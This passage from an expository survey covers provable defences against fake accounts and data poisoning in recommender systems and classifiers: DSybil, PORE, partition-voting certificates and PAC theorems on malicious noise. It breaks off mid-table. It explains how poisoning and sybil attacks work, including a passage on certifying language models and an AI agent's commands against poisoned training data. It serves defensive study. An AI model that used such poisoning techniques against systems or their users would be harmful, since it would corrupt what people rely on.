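KL distortion is also calculated as if Alice's ratings followed the probabilities that the system would have learned from honest profiles. A real Alice may have tastes that few honest profiles share. If the fakes match her tastes better, each rating she gives moves weight towards them. But the inequality in the proof holds for every list of ratings, so the manipulated system still gives her actual ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the clean system would have given them. Under the usual logarithmic score for forecasts, the fakes can therefore worsen the total score of her predictions by at most ln(1/(1 − r)), whatever her tastes. They may change her predictions a great deal, but they can't make them much worse overall than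 the clean system's predictions, which may have been poor.

### Where nearest neighbours fail

Yan and Van Roy prove that nearest-neighbour recommenders have no such bound, using an example that works for a catalogue of any size. The table shows this example for four books. All honest readers like Books 1 and 3 and dislike Books 2 and 4, but some have not rated every book. The attacker copies each honest profile and fills in the missing ratings with the wrong opinions.

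| Profile | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Honest 3 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Honest 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Fake 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Alice shares the honest readers' taste and has rated the first two books 1 and 0. To predict her rating for Book 3, the recommender averages the ratings of the people who have rated it and agree with her most. These are Honest 1, Fake 1 and Fake 2, and their average is 2/3. Without the fakes, the prediction would be 1. After Alice rates Book 3, Fake 2 no longer agrees with her as much as the others do, so the prediction for Book 4 is correct. But in a longer catalogue, new fakes rate Book 5, and they have agreed with her on everything up to then. The prediction is therefore off by 1/3 on every second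 book, and the RMS distortion is 1/(3√2), or about 0.24, no matter how many books she rates.

Half of the profiles in this example are fake. For a linear recommender with the same share of fakes, the bound is below 0.24 after seven ratings and keeps falling. The nearest-neighbour system differs because it loses honest profiles along with the fakes as Alice's history grows, since few people have rated all the same books. A wrong prediction for Book 3 does not improve the choice of neighbours for Book 5. Yan and Van Roy accept that someone could design a nearest-neighbour method that handles this example, but it would be hard to know whether it handled all the others.

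### A weaker theorem and a test on Netflix ratings

Few practical recommenders are exactly linear, so Yan and Van Roy extend their theorem to asymptotically linear recommenders, which get closer to averaging as the data grows. One example is naive Bayes, which sorts users into groups and treats the ratings within each group as independent.

The extension guarantees the same bound, up to any small margin, only with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of profiles grows, and only if the honest profiles and the fake ones each come independently from a fixed distribution. An attacker who tailors each profile to a particular dataset does not meet this condition. A more recent theoretical paper, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024), is narrower still. It analyses how adding deliberate disturbances during training affects the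 error when fake users are present, but only within one simplified model of a recommender, so it does not provide a bound for every attack.

Yan and Van Roy also tested three recommenders on real ratings from Netflix. They sampled 5,000 users and 500 films, used 4,000 of the users as honest training data, and predicted the ratings of the other 1,000. They then added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles to the training data, so that fakes made up 10%, 30% or 50% of it. The fake profiles contained top marks for 250 of the films and random ratings for the rest, following the distribution of each film's real ratings.

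The experiment tracked predictions over each user's first 40 ratings. After 40 ratings, the bound on RMS distortion is 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09 for the three shares. Kernel density estimation and naive Bayes stayed below the bound throughout, while a method using ten nearest neighbours far exceeded it. For naive Bayes, the evidence of robustness is only empirical, because the experiment tried one type of attack and the data did not clearly meet the conditions of the weaker theorem.

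The robust methods were at least as accurate as nearest neighbours. For users with long histories, naive Bayes had the smallest prediction error of the three methods and nearest neighbours had the largest. All three did worse than Netflix's system, which had an error of 0.238 on the same scale, but Yan and Van Roy had not tuned them to match it.

Some of the robustness of kernel density estimation comes from its more cautious predictions, though. Suppose half of the honest profiles like a film and the other half have not rated it. The nearest-neighbour method ignores the blanks and predicts 1, while the kernel method predicts about 0.75. If the attacker adds an equal number of profiles, half of which dislike the film and half of which leave it blank, both predictions fall to 0.5. The kernel method's prediction is distorted half as much, partly because it was closer to 0.5 before the attack.

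### DSybil

Neither result helps much where only a few honest people vote on each item. On Digg, the average story in one year of data had 1,239 votes, which an attacker with a network of hijacked computers could easily outnumber. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) proposed a recommender for this situation. In each round, a user called Alice picks one item, such as a news story, from a new set. Each item is either good or bad for her, and users can only vote in favour of items. Her loss is the number of bad items she picks, so it includes every kind of harm, whenever it happens.

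DSybil keeps a separate trust score for each account on Alice's behalf, starting at zero. With a threshold of 1, its rules are:

- If the voters for some story have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil recommends that story. Yu and colleagues call such a story overwhelming. If there is none, DSybil picks a story at random.
- If a randomly picked story turns out to be good, DSybil divides 0.5 of trust among its voters who had none, and then doubles the trust of all its voters.
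- If an overwhelming story turns out to be good, nobody's trust changes.
- If a story turns out to be bad, all its voters lose half their trust.

The third rule seems odd because it denies honest voters credit for good advice. Without it, though, Eve's accounts could all gain trust by voting for stories that were going to reach Alice anyway. After a few dozen rounds, each account would have enough trust to promote a bad story on its own, and the loss would grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Eve can exploit the Influence Limiter in a similar way, earning easy credit by being the first to praise a popular novel. Yu and colleagues point out that rewarding early voters does not prevent such attacks, because sybils can rush to vote first.

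The proof relies on a small group of guides, honest users who share Alice's taste. Let D be the smallest number of guides who together have voted for a fraction f of the good stories, say 60%. DSybil does not need to identify them. Whenever it randomly picks a good story that a guide voted for, that guide's trust doubles. Suppose at most M fake accounts vote for any one story. Each guide then starts with trust of at least about 0.5/M, and nobody's trust can exceed 2, so each guide's trust can double only about log₂(4M) times. With ten billion fake accounts, each guide's trust can double at most 36 times, or 180 times in total for five guides.

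This limits how often DSybil has to pick at random. If half of the stories are good and the guides have voted for 60% of these, each random pick has at least a 30% chance of using up one of the 180 doublings, so on average there are at most 600 random picks. Each time DSybil recommends a bad overwhelming story, at least 0.5 of trust is destroyed. The sybils can gain trust only when a random pick is good, and only a limited amount each time, so the number of bad overwhelming stories DSybil recommends is limited too. Alice's expected loss is therefore of the order of D × log M, even against the best possible attack.

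No algorithm can do much better. Suppose each round offers one good and one bad story, and half of the accounts with perfect records vote for each. Any recommender will be wrong half the time, and each round exposes only half of the remaining fakes, so it takes about log₂ M rounds to find one guide among M accounts. Yu and colleagues prove that when half of the stories are good, the worst-case loss is at least ½ × D × log₂ M, with the logarithm rounded down. With five guides and ten billion fakes, that is about 82 bad stories. The bound holds even if honest users can vote against bad stories.

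The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on D. Yu and colleagues estimated D from a year of Digg data with 496,622 users, 36,103 stories and nearly 45 million votes. Even if only one user in a hundred shared Alice's taste, fewer than five guides were enough to cover 60% of the stories, because a few people vote on a huge number of stories. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240 guides. Digg's data did not show who agreed with whom, so Yu and colleagues chose the like-minded users at random. This may make the estimate less reliable, because the heaviest voters' choices may not predict what people with unusual interests like.

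DSybil can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, as long as no more than M of them vote for the same item. This doesn't contradict the impossibility of withstanding unlimited fake accounts, because M is finite and the loss grows with it. To limit M, DSybil starts setting weekly computing puzzles once an item receives about a billion votes. Douceur showed that an attacker can accumulate identities by passing sign-up tests one after another, but a puzzle that each account must solve again every week limits how many can be active at once. If each puzzle takes a minute, casting ten billion votes for one story would require about a million hijacked computers. In experiments simulating an attack of this size on the Digg data, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad. The figure fell to 6% if the user had been using the system for a day before the attack began, and to 4%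 after a month of use.

The proof also assumes that at least a fixed share p of the items in each round are good, and the loss grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. This could be a problem on a site where anyone can submit stories, because an attacker can reduce p without voting by flooding the site with bad ones. Most of this dependence is unavoidable, because the lower bound also contains 1/p, reduced only by a logarithm. Yu and colleagues also restrict their claims to good-or-bad recommendations, which excludes sites such as Amazon and Netflix, where users expect finer distinctions.

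### How the cost grows with the number of fakes

The bound for linear filtering depends on r, the share of profiles that are fake. With H honest profiles and m fake ones, ln(1/(1 − r)) equals ln(1 + m/H), so this bound, like the other two, grows with the logarithm of the number of fakes. The table compares a million fakes with a billion. It assumes that c is 1 for the Influence Limiter, that linear filtering has 4,000 honest profiles and a target RMS distortion of 0.05, and that DSybil has five guides.

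| | Limit on the attacker | Measure of cost | One million fakes | One billion fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence Limiter | Total number of accounts | Information discarded per genuine rater, up to a constant factor | 13.8 nats | 20.7 nats |
| Linear filtering | Share of all profiles | Ratings needed from Alice | 1,105 | 2,486 |
| DSybil | Fake votes per item | Times the guides' trust can double | 110 | 160 |

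This slow growth favours the defender, because using a thousand times as many accounts probably makes an attack far more expensive but multiplies the costs in the table by only 1.5 to 2.3.

These defences burden different people. The Influence Limiter makes honest newcomers wait before they have influence, linear filtering makes Alice rate more products before she can rely on the predictions, and DSybil makes her read some bad stories. Recruiting more honest users helps less than one might expect, since under linear filtering, doubling their number only cancels out a doubling of the fakes. Yu and colleagues find much the same for DSybil, where having each guide vote on many items helps far more because it reduces D.

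### Sharing evidence between users

The Influence Limiter and DSybil both learn whom to trust separately for each user, or for each group of users with the same recommendations. If a thousand people have the same taste, each of them may have to discover the same fake accounts. Resnick and Sami left open the problem of how to pool this evidence safely, and Christiano (2014) gave one of the first solutions. Users in this setting repeatedly decide whether to interact with items such as films or restaurants. The solution guarantees that any group of honest users does nearly as well as if it had known the best set of items in advance and used only those.

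Christiano's *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017) develops this into a general theory. The guarantees hold for every group of users at once, even if manipulators are in the majority. The algorithm needs no information about which group is honest, and the theory defines honest users only as members of the group one cares about. People who merely share an unusual taste get the same protection.

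In the version for collaborative filtering, each interaction brings a loss between −1 and 1, where a negative loss is a benefit. For N users and items and T decisions, the group's expected total loss is at most

*the loss with the best set of items + O(ηT + N/η²)*

where the designer chooses η, and O(·) hides a constant factor. The best choice makes the two terms equal and gives an extra loss of the order of N^(1/3) × T^(2/3), or (N/T)^(1/3) per decision. To halve the extra loss per decision, the system therefore needs eight times as many decisions for the same number of participants. Christiano also proves that no algorithm can reduce the total extra loss below the order of √(NT), which leaves a gap between what the algorithm achieves and what might be possible.

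This is much larger than log M, but the task is harder. DSybil has to find a few guides for one person, while Christiano's algorithm in effect has to find the right group among all possible groups. N participants can form 2^N groups, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N. There are too many groups to search, so the algorithm solves an easier approximate problem at each step. Even so, its running time grows faster than the square of the number of users, which would be very slow on a large service.

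Knowing who is friends with whom can reduce the damage. Even if there are many fake accounts, few honest people befriend them, and Christiano shows that the bounds can then depend on the share of honest users' friendships that are with dishonest users. For predictions, the guarantee can be meaningful even if each user makes only one decision. *Dependable Filtering* also uses a social network, and limits an attack according to how many honest users the attacker has fooled into trusting her, however many identities she creates.

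Yu and colleagues had already argued that friendships alone are too weak to keep fake accounts out of recommenders. Suppose each user has ten friends and an attacker takes over 0.1% of the honest accounts. The number of friendships she controls then equals 1% of the number of users, and even the best defence of this type may admit about one fake account per friendship. If only 1% of honest users vote on an item, the fakes can match their votes. Christiano combines the friendship network with feedback on past decisions, which continues to reduce the influence of fakes that get in.

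Even with a proven limit on the damage, enough manipulators can do great harm, because the limit grows with every account they add. Christiano suggests charging each new user an entry fee and sharing the money among the other users, so that the fees from fake accounts would compensate them for the harm. Working out such a scheme remained an open problem in the 2017 thesis.

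## Certificates computed for a particular dataset

Bounds on total damage still allow large changes to individual outputs. Under linear filtering, for example, Eve could raise the predicted chance that Alice likes Eve's book from near zero to 50% without exceeding the permitted average distortion. Each certificate covers a single output, and the guarantee can be strong if the data strongly support that output.

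### Voting over separate parts of the data

Most certificates against poisoning are for classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. The best-known method, from Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and combines their predictions by vote.

Suppose 250 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the training emails, vote on a new email, and 150 call it spam while 100 do not. Each training email belongs to only one part, so a poisoned one can change at most one vote. At worst, it changes a "spam" vote to "not spam" and cuts the lead by 2, so after any 24 poisoned emails the result is still at least 126 to 124. A 25th could produce a tie, and the answer would then depend on the rule for breaking ties.

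This argument fails if a poisoned example can affect any part but its own. If the system assigned examples in order of arrival, one extra example at the front would move all the others to different parts. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image by its own content, using the sum of its pixel values. They also sort each part and fix the random seeds, so the same data always produce the same votes. An attacker can work out which part her image will land in, but the image can still change only one vote.

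Removing an example also changes at most one vote, so the certificate is useful even if the data are already poisoned. Suppose 20 of the emails behind the vote of 150 to 100 were fake. Removing them would change at most 20 votes, so the clean data would have given the same answer. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that this kind of certificate doesn't assume clean training data. The certificate for the product page was weaker in this respect, because it covered only ratings added later.

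The table shows Levine and Feizi's 2020 results. The last column gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
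| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

The guarantee covers almost 1% of the training data for digits, but only about 0.02% for photographs. With k parts, no certificate can exceed k/2. Adding parts raises this limit but leaves fewer examples for each classifier. With 250 parts, each photograph classifier learned from about 200 images and was right only 35% of the time.

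### Progress since 2020

One way to improve the trade-off is to make more use of each training example. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several classifiers. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, kept the original voting scheme but also trained the classifiers on automatically altered copies of the images. At similar accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of poisoned images the system could withstand for photographs and more than tripled it for traffic signs.

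Guarantees are much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because all the classifiers can then learn general visual features from the whole set of images, which the attacker can't alter. With the training data split into 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's method for this case withstood 392 changed labels on the photographs, at 89% accuracy.

The usual proof assumes that one changed label is enough to flip a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels it would take to flip each vote. On the photographs, this let 10 classifiers withstand a median of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 classifiers of the same type withstood 173. Both figures are below the 392 from 2020, which came from a different type of classifier, so the main gain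 is needing fewer classifiers. A single classifier trained on all the photographs did better still, with some outputs certified against as many as 1,000 changes. But the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks, and a guarantee against changed labels doesn't cover fake profiles.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition voting as the state of the art against general poisoning. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) may be a rival, since it gives exact certificates for ordinary training without voting. An exact certificate gives the smallest number of poisoned examples that can defeat the model, whereas a voting certificate gives only a number that is certainly safe. Exact certification can take a lot of computation, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method for changed labels was practical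 only for a few hundred training examples.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that sparse data are a problem for partition voting. Their task was to classify the nodes of a graph, which are joined by edges. On one standard graph with seven classes, dividing the labels into 281 parts left about four labels in each. Even with 80 parts, accuracy fell from 79% to about 40%. They improved the results by having each classifier generate extra labels and edges from its own part. Their certificates cover changed labels and changed edges, but not new nodes.

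A recommender's data is also sparse, and splitting it into separate parts causes another problem. Alice's ratings would be in only one part, and many recommenders can serve only the users they were trained on. Unless the operator copied her ratings into every part, only one voter could recommend anything to her.

### PORE

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, get round this by using random samples of users that overlap. They call a recommender (e, r)-provably robust for Alice if the following holds for a chosen set of items:

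*With at most e fake users, whatever ratings they give, at least r items from the set are among Alice's top N recommendations.*

The set can be the N items she would have seen without an attack. It can also be the test-set items she is known to have rated. In that case, r/N is a guaranteed minimum for precision, the share of recommendations that are in that set.

PORE draws a random sample of s users, trains an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone, and takes the recommender's top few films for Alice. If the sample doesn't include Alice, she gets no recommendations from it. PORE repeats this with many samples. A film's item probability is the share of all possible samples that would lead to the film being recommended to her, and PORE shows her the N films with the highest item probabilities.

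Fake users cannot affect a sample that contains none of them. For every other sample, the proof assumes the worst case, in which a single fake user controls the recommendation completely. A film therefore keeps its votes from the clean samples, and the attacker can give all the remaining votes to its rivals. But each sample has a fixed number of votes, so an attacker who wants to replace several films has to split her votes among several rivals. Jia and colleagues' theorem accounts for this split, so it gives a stronger guarantee than applying a classifier certificate to each film separately.

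Suppose there are 943 honest users, each sample contains 50 users and casts one vote, and ten films share Alice's votes equally. Eve adds seven fake users. About 69% of the samples that include Alice contain no fake users, so each of the ten films keeps at least 6.9% of the votes. Eve controls the other 31%, which is enough to lift four rivals above 6.9% but not five, so six of the ten films are safe. The table shows the theorem's results for other numbers of fake users, and for samples of 200, the default size Jia and colleagues used for a dataset with 943 users.

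| Fake users | Alice's samples without fakes (samples of 50) | Safe films out of ten (samples of 50) | Safe films out of ten (samples of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 90% | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 77% | 7 | 0 |
| 7 | 69% | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 59% | 3 | 0 |
| 14 | 48% | 0 | 0 |

Real votes are less even, and the guarantee for a film with a large share of them can hold against more fakes. But the guarantee always weakens quickly, because each extra fake user makes a sample more likely to include a fake. With ten fakes, a random sample of 50 users has about a 58% chance of containing none of them. With 100 fakes, the chance is under 1%. For samples of 200, it is about 9% with only ten fakes. The bounds on total damage can handle millions of accounts, while a certificate like this one may be useless after a dozen. Smaller samples would keep the guarantee valid against more fakes, but they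 give each recommender less to learn from.

Nobody can train a recommender on every possible sample of 200 users, so Jia and colleagues trained one on each of 100,000 random samples and estimated the item probabilities. They used the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to calculate limits on a probability from a count. For example, if 2,120 of the 100,000 samples recommend a film to Alice, its item probability is almost certainly between 0.019 and 0.024. The certificate uses the lower limit for the films it protects and the upper limit for competing films. Jia and colleagues divided a total error probability of 0.001 among all users and films, leaving less than one in a billion for each estimate. The chance that even one user's r is wrong is therefore at most 0.1%.

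PORE was tested on the MovieLens film ratings, with 75% of each user's ratings used for training and the rest used to check the recommendations. The table shows precision for the top ten recommended films without an attack, for two common recommendation algorithms.

| Dataset | Algorithm | Ordinary training | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 943 users | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 943 users | Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
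| 6,040 users | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| 6,040 users | Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

Voting barely reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it. Jia and colleagues measured accuracy with samples of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the default 200 and 500 in the robustness tests, but found similar accuracy with other sizes. Larger samples gave better guarantees against one or two fake users and worse ones against many. On a dataset with ten million ratings, the certificate borrowed from classifiers fell to zero with a single fake user, while PORE still gave a guarantee.

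### The places left open

If r is 6 out of 10, an attacker may still fill the other four places, and promoting a product takes only one. In the example with samples of 50, two fake users are enough to remove the guarantee that all ten films keep their places. Even if a shop had a certificate of r = 9 for every customer, Eve's book might appear in every customer's list. Jia and colleagues restrict their claim to attacks that try to make recommendations worse in general. For attacks that promote a particular product, they suggest that future work should limit the number of users who see it.

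An attack may fail even when there is no certificate, since one fake among 50 users often won't control the result. But PORE's theorem covers only added users, so, like the certificate for the product page, it doesn't account for fakes already in the ratings.

Ghitu and Wicker have since developed certificates for language models that protect against one specific bad output. Suppose 250 models vote on the next word of an answer. One harmless word gets 100 votes, another gets 90, a dangerous word gets 5, and the rest are scattered. Five poisoned examples might be enough to change the winner. But making the dangerous word win takes about 60, because the attacker has to bring both leading words below it. Ghitu and Wicker certified an AI agent's choice of commands against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. The method is slow because many models have to run for every answer.

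A shop could count votes in the same way to guarantee that a product stays out of a top-ten list. The guarantee would be weaker than the one for a single winning word, because the product would only have to overtake the tenth item.

### Fake nodes in a graph

One can also treat a recommender as a graph in which users and items are nodes and ratings are edges. A fake profile is then a new node with its own edges. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) certifies outputs against an attacker who can add a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of edges. In PORE, by contrast, each fake user can rate every item.

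Their method is a form of randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of the data and takes a majority vote. For images, the usual alteration is random noise, but the survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) notes that noise is hard to apply to the discrete data in recommenders. Lai and colleagues delete parts of the graph instead. As in PORE, the guarantee comes from the copies that contain no part of the attack.

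Some defences randomly delete both nodes and edges from each copy of the graph, because deleting edges alone would rarely remove a whole attack. Suppose an attacker adds 10 nodes with 5 edges each. If each edge has an 80% chance of being deleted, all 50 will be gone in only about one copy in 70,000. If each node also has a 90% chance of being deleted along with its edges, about half of the copies will be free of the attack. This also leaves the classifier with only a small fraction of the honest nodes, which can reduce its accuracy.

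Two versions of the method guaranteed correct answers for 35% and 55% of the test nodes when the attacker added 10 nodes with up to 5 edges each. Two older methods that Lai and colleagues had adapted guaranteed none. The researchers also report better certified results than PORE's on recommendation. Part of the advantage comes from assuming a weaker attacker, since limiting the edges per added node means limiting the ratings per fake account. A shop could enforce such a limit, but five ratings would be far too few for honest users, who average 106 in the smaller MovieLens dataset.

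### Filtering and average error

An older approach tries to remove poisoned examples before training. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) presents a method for computing an approximate upper bound on the average error that any attack can cause, given a dataset, a filter that discards unusual examples, and a number of poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi point out that this guarantee covers overall accuracy but not the prediction for a particular input.

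Such a bound depends heavily on the data. Two image datasets were hard to poison even when only a simple filter defended them. But for a dataset of film reviews, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang found an attack that raised the error from 12% to 23% by adding only 3% poisoned data. The bound also assumes that the dataset is large enough for training error to predict error on new data, and that unusual honest examples have little effect on the trained system.

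The same three researchers later showed how weak such filters can be in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022). One method was to place poisoned examples close together, so that a filter that removes isolated examples keeps them all. With 3% poisoned data, their attacks raised the error on the film reviews to 29%, and on a set of emails from 3% to 24%. These results don't disprove the earlier calculation, which applies only to a stated filter under its assumptions. But a bound for one filter is no evidence about another, and an operator can't assume that examples that look normal are harmless.

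### The lethal dose conjecture

Better methods may keep raising the certified numbers, but possibly only up to a limit. Wang and colleagues propose such a limit in their lethal dose conjecture. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method can usually classify a given input correctly. They conjecture that, with N training examples, no defence can withstand more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. They assume that the attacker can add and remove examples and knows the distribution of the clean data.

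Pure memorisation is the clearest case. Suppose a system has to learn 1,000 unrelated facts from 50,000 examples, each of which states one fact chosen at random. It needs about 1,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular fact. But each fact appears only about 50 times, so an attacker who replaces those 50 examples can make the system learn whatever she likes in its place. The number of examples needed to learn a fact multiplied by the number needed to corrupt it is about 50,000, the size of the dataset. An obscure book with few honest ratings is vulnerable for the same reason.

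Wang and colleagues prove this inverse relation for memorisation and for a task in which the system only has to match groups of inputs to their names. They also give a more general argument, similar to the swap argument. Suppose two possible worlds produce slightly different data and have different right answers. Because the data differ so little, a learner needs many clean examples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker needs to change only a small share of the data to make one world look like the other.

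If the conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. Dividing N examples into parts of size n gives N/n classifiers that are usually right, so the correct label wins the vote by a large enough margin to withstand a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. Getting stronger certificates would mean finding methods that learn from less data, as Wang and colleagues did with their altered images.

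*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) discusses theorems that fit this pattern, although they concern the worst distribution of data and not a single task. The attacker can corrupt a share η of the training data to cause an error on one chosen input. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that when some rule in the class under study fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest achievable error is of the order of d × η, where d measures how varied the rules in the class are. Without an attacker, n examples give an error of the order of d/n. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that when no rule fits perfectly, the lowest achievable extra error, compared with the best rule, is roughly √(d × η), against √(d/n) without an attacker. In both cases, corrupting a share η of the data leads to about the same error as training on only 1/η clean examples.

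The conjecture concerns an attack on one known input. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging over inputs to cover attacks on overall accuracy, but *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that such an attack has to use the same poisoned examples against every input, whereas attacks on individual inputs can each use different ones.

Nobody seems to have published a general proof or refutation of the conjecture, but it seems to need a qualification when data are noisy. Suppose 51% of honest people like a film and a system has to determine whether the majority do. It needs about 4,100 honest votes to be right 90% of the time. With a million votes, the conjecture would put the ceiling at around 240 fakes, give or take a constant factor. But the honest lead is 20,000 votes, so a simple count withstands nearly 20,000 fakes. The gap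 grows without limit as the majority gets narrower, so no single constant works for every case. The ceiling is therefore more believable for tasks with clear right answers than for matters of taste.

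## Theorems about learning from partly corrupted data

The lethal dose conjecture has no general proof, but researchers have proved several related limits that hold for every learner. Most of these theorems build on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard that Valiant introduced in 1984. In PAC learning, the learner receives examples drawn independently from a fixed source and must, with high probability, find a rule that errs on at most a share ε of new examples from that source. In 1985, Valiant added an attacker who supplies some of the examples.

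### How much hostile data a learner can tolerate

In Valiant's model, each example has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the source of the honest examples and everything the learner has done so far. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the probability that an example comes from the attacker is ε/(1 + ε) or more. A learner can therefore guarantee an error below 10% only if this probability is less than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

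The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the learner. In a simplified version, a tenth of honest emails mention lotteries, and a spam filter has to learn whether these emails are spam. The filter receives 1,000 honest emails and 100 from the attacker.

- If lottery emails are spam, the honest data contain 100 of them marked as spam, and the attacker adds 100 marked as legitimate.
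- If lottery emails are legitimate, the honest data contain 100 of them marked as legitimate, and the attacker adds 100 marked as spam.

The filter receives the same 1,100 emails in both cases, so its output must be wrong in one of them, where it misclassifies a tenth of all honest emails. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

This argument works like the swap argument for book ratings, but the attacker needs far fewer fakes because she only has to match the honest examples of one uncommon type, not the whole honest population. The theorem applies to almost any class of rules, but only to learners that must work for every possible source of honest data. If an operator knew that each type of email made up at least 30% of honest mail, an attacker with 9.1% of the data could not produce enough fakes to match any one type.

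Random errors do much less harm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes adversarial noise from benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way. If 40% of labels were wrong at random, about 60 of 100 lottery emails would still have the right label, so the majority label would be correct. Angluin and Laird showed in 1988 that efficient algorithms can learn some classes of rules at any rate of random label errors below 50%.

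Kearns and Li also proved that learners can tolerate a share of corrupted examples within a constant factor of their limit. If the attacker supplies less than ε/4 of the examples, the learner only has to find a rule that disagrees with at most ε/2 of a large sample. If ε is 10% and the attacker supplies 2.5% of the examples, the correct rule disagrees with at most about 2.5% of the sample, while any rule with an error of 10% or more disagrees with at least about 9.75%, so a cut-off of 5% separates them. For a million candidate rules and 99% confidence, the proof requires about 4,600 examples of each class.

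A learner needs much more data as the attacker's share of the examples approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the share is Δ below the limit, a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which rules in the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. With ε at 10% and d at 10, the formula gives about 1,800 examples when the attacker's share is 8% and about 132,000 when it is 9%, ignoring constant factors.

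Checking every candidate rule may also take too long. Kearns and Li instead run an ordinary learner many times on fresh samples and keep the rule that best fits another sample. Suppose the learner needs 500 clean examples to reach 1.25% error. If 1.2% of the data are hostile, about one run in 420 will contain no hostile examples. This method tolerates much less hostile data than 9.1%, but it works for any class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn from clean data.

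A learner can be far more vulnerable to hostile data if it sees only positive examples. For rules that depend only on how many of 101 yes-or-no features an item has, Kearns and Li proved that a learner with only positive examples tolerates less than 0.1% hostile data if its error must stay below 10%. With both positive and negative examples, a simple counting algorithm tolerates 1.25%. Services that record only purchases or likes might be similarly vulnerable, although the theorem covers only certain classes of rules.

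### Averages in many dimensions

Many learners average long lists of numbers. Suppose each honest user contributes a point with 10,000 coordinates, and the honest points have a standard deviation of σ in every direction. Small deviations in many coordinates add up, so a typical honest point is about 100σ from the true mean. An attacker who controls 1% of the points can place them all 100σ away in the same direction. Each point is no farther from the mean than a typical honest point, but together they move the average by σ. In a million dimensions, the same attack would move it by 10σ.

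A filter can catch these points by measuring variance instead of distance. In the attacker's chosen direction, the honest points have variance σ², and her points raise it to about 100σ². *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a filter of this kind that Diakonikolas and colleagues had proposed. The filter finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is too large, it removes the points responsible and repeats.

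The remaining error does not depend on the number of dimensions. To move the mean by a distance s, an attacker who controls a share η of the points has to place them about s/η from the honest mean on average, which adds about s²/η to the variance in that direction. If the filter leaves no direction with more than twice the honest variance σ², s can be at most about σ√η, or 0.1σ for 1% fakes. Tight clusters of fakes, which defeated the simpler filters in the film-review experiments, don't help the attacker here, because points that pull the mean the same way also raise the variance in that direction.

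All of this depends on the honest data having limited variance in every direction. Even then, no method can remove the error completely. Suppose 99% of the points are at zero and 1% are at 10σ. If the outliers are fake, the true mean is zero. But they could also be honest, because the variance would still be just under σ², and then the mean is 0.1σ. Any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05σ in one of the two cases.

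The early guarantees relied on different assumptions. The table gives Charikar and colleagues' comparison of them when a quarter of the data are false, with constant factors omitted.

| | Assumption about honest data | Points needed in d dimensions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues (2016) | Limited fourth moments, so few extreme values | d | σ√(log d) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016) | Normal distribution | d³ | σ |
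| Charikar and colleagues | Limited variance | d | σ |

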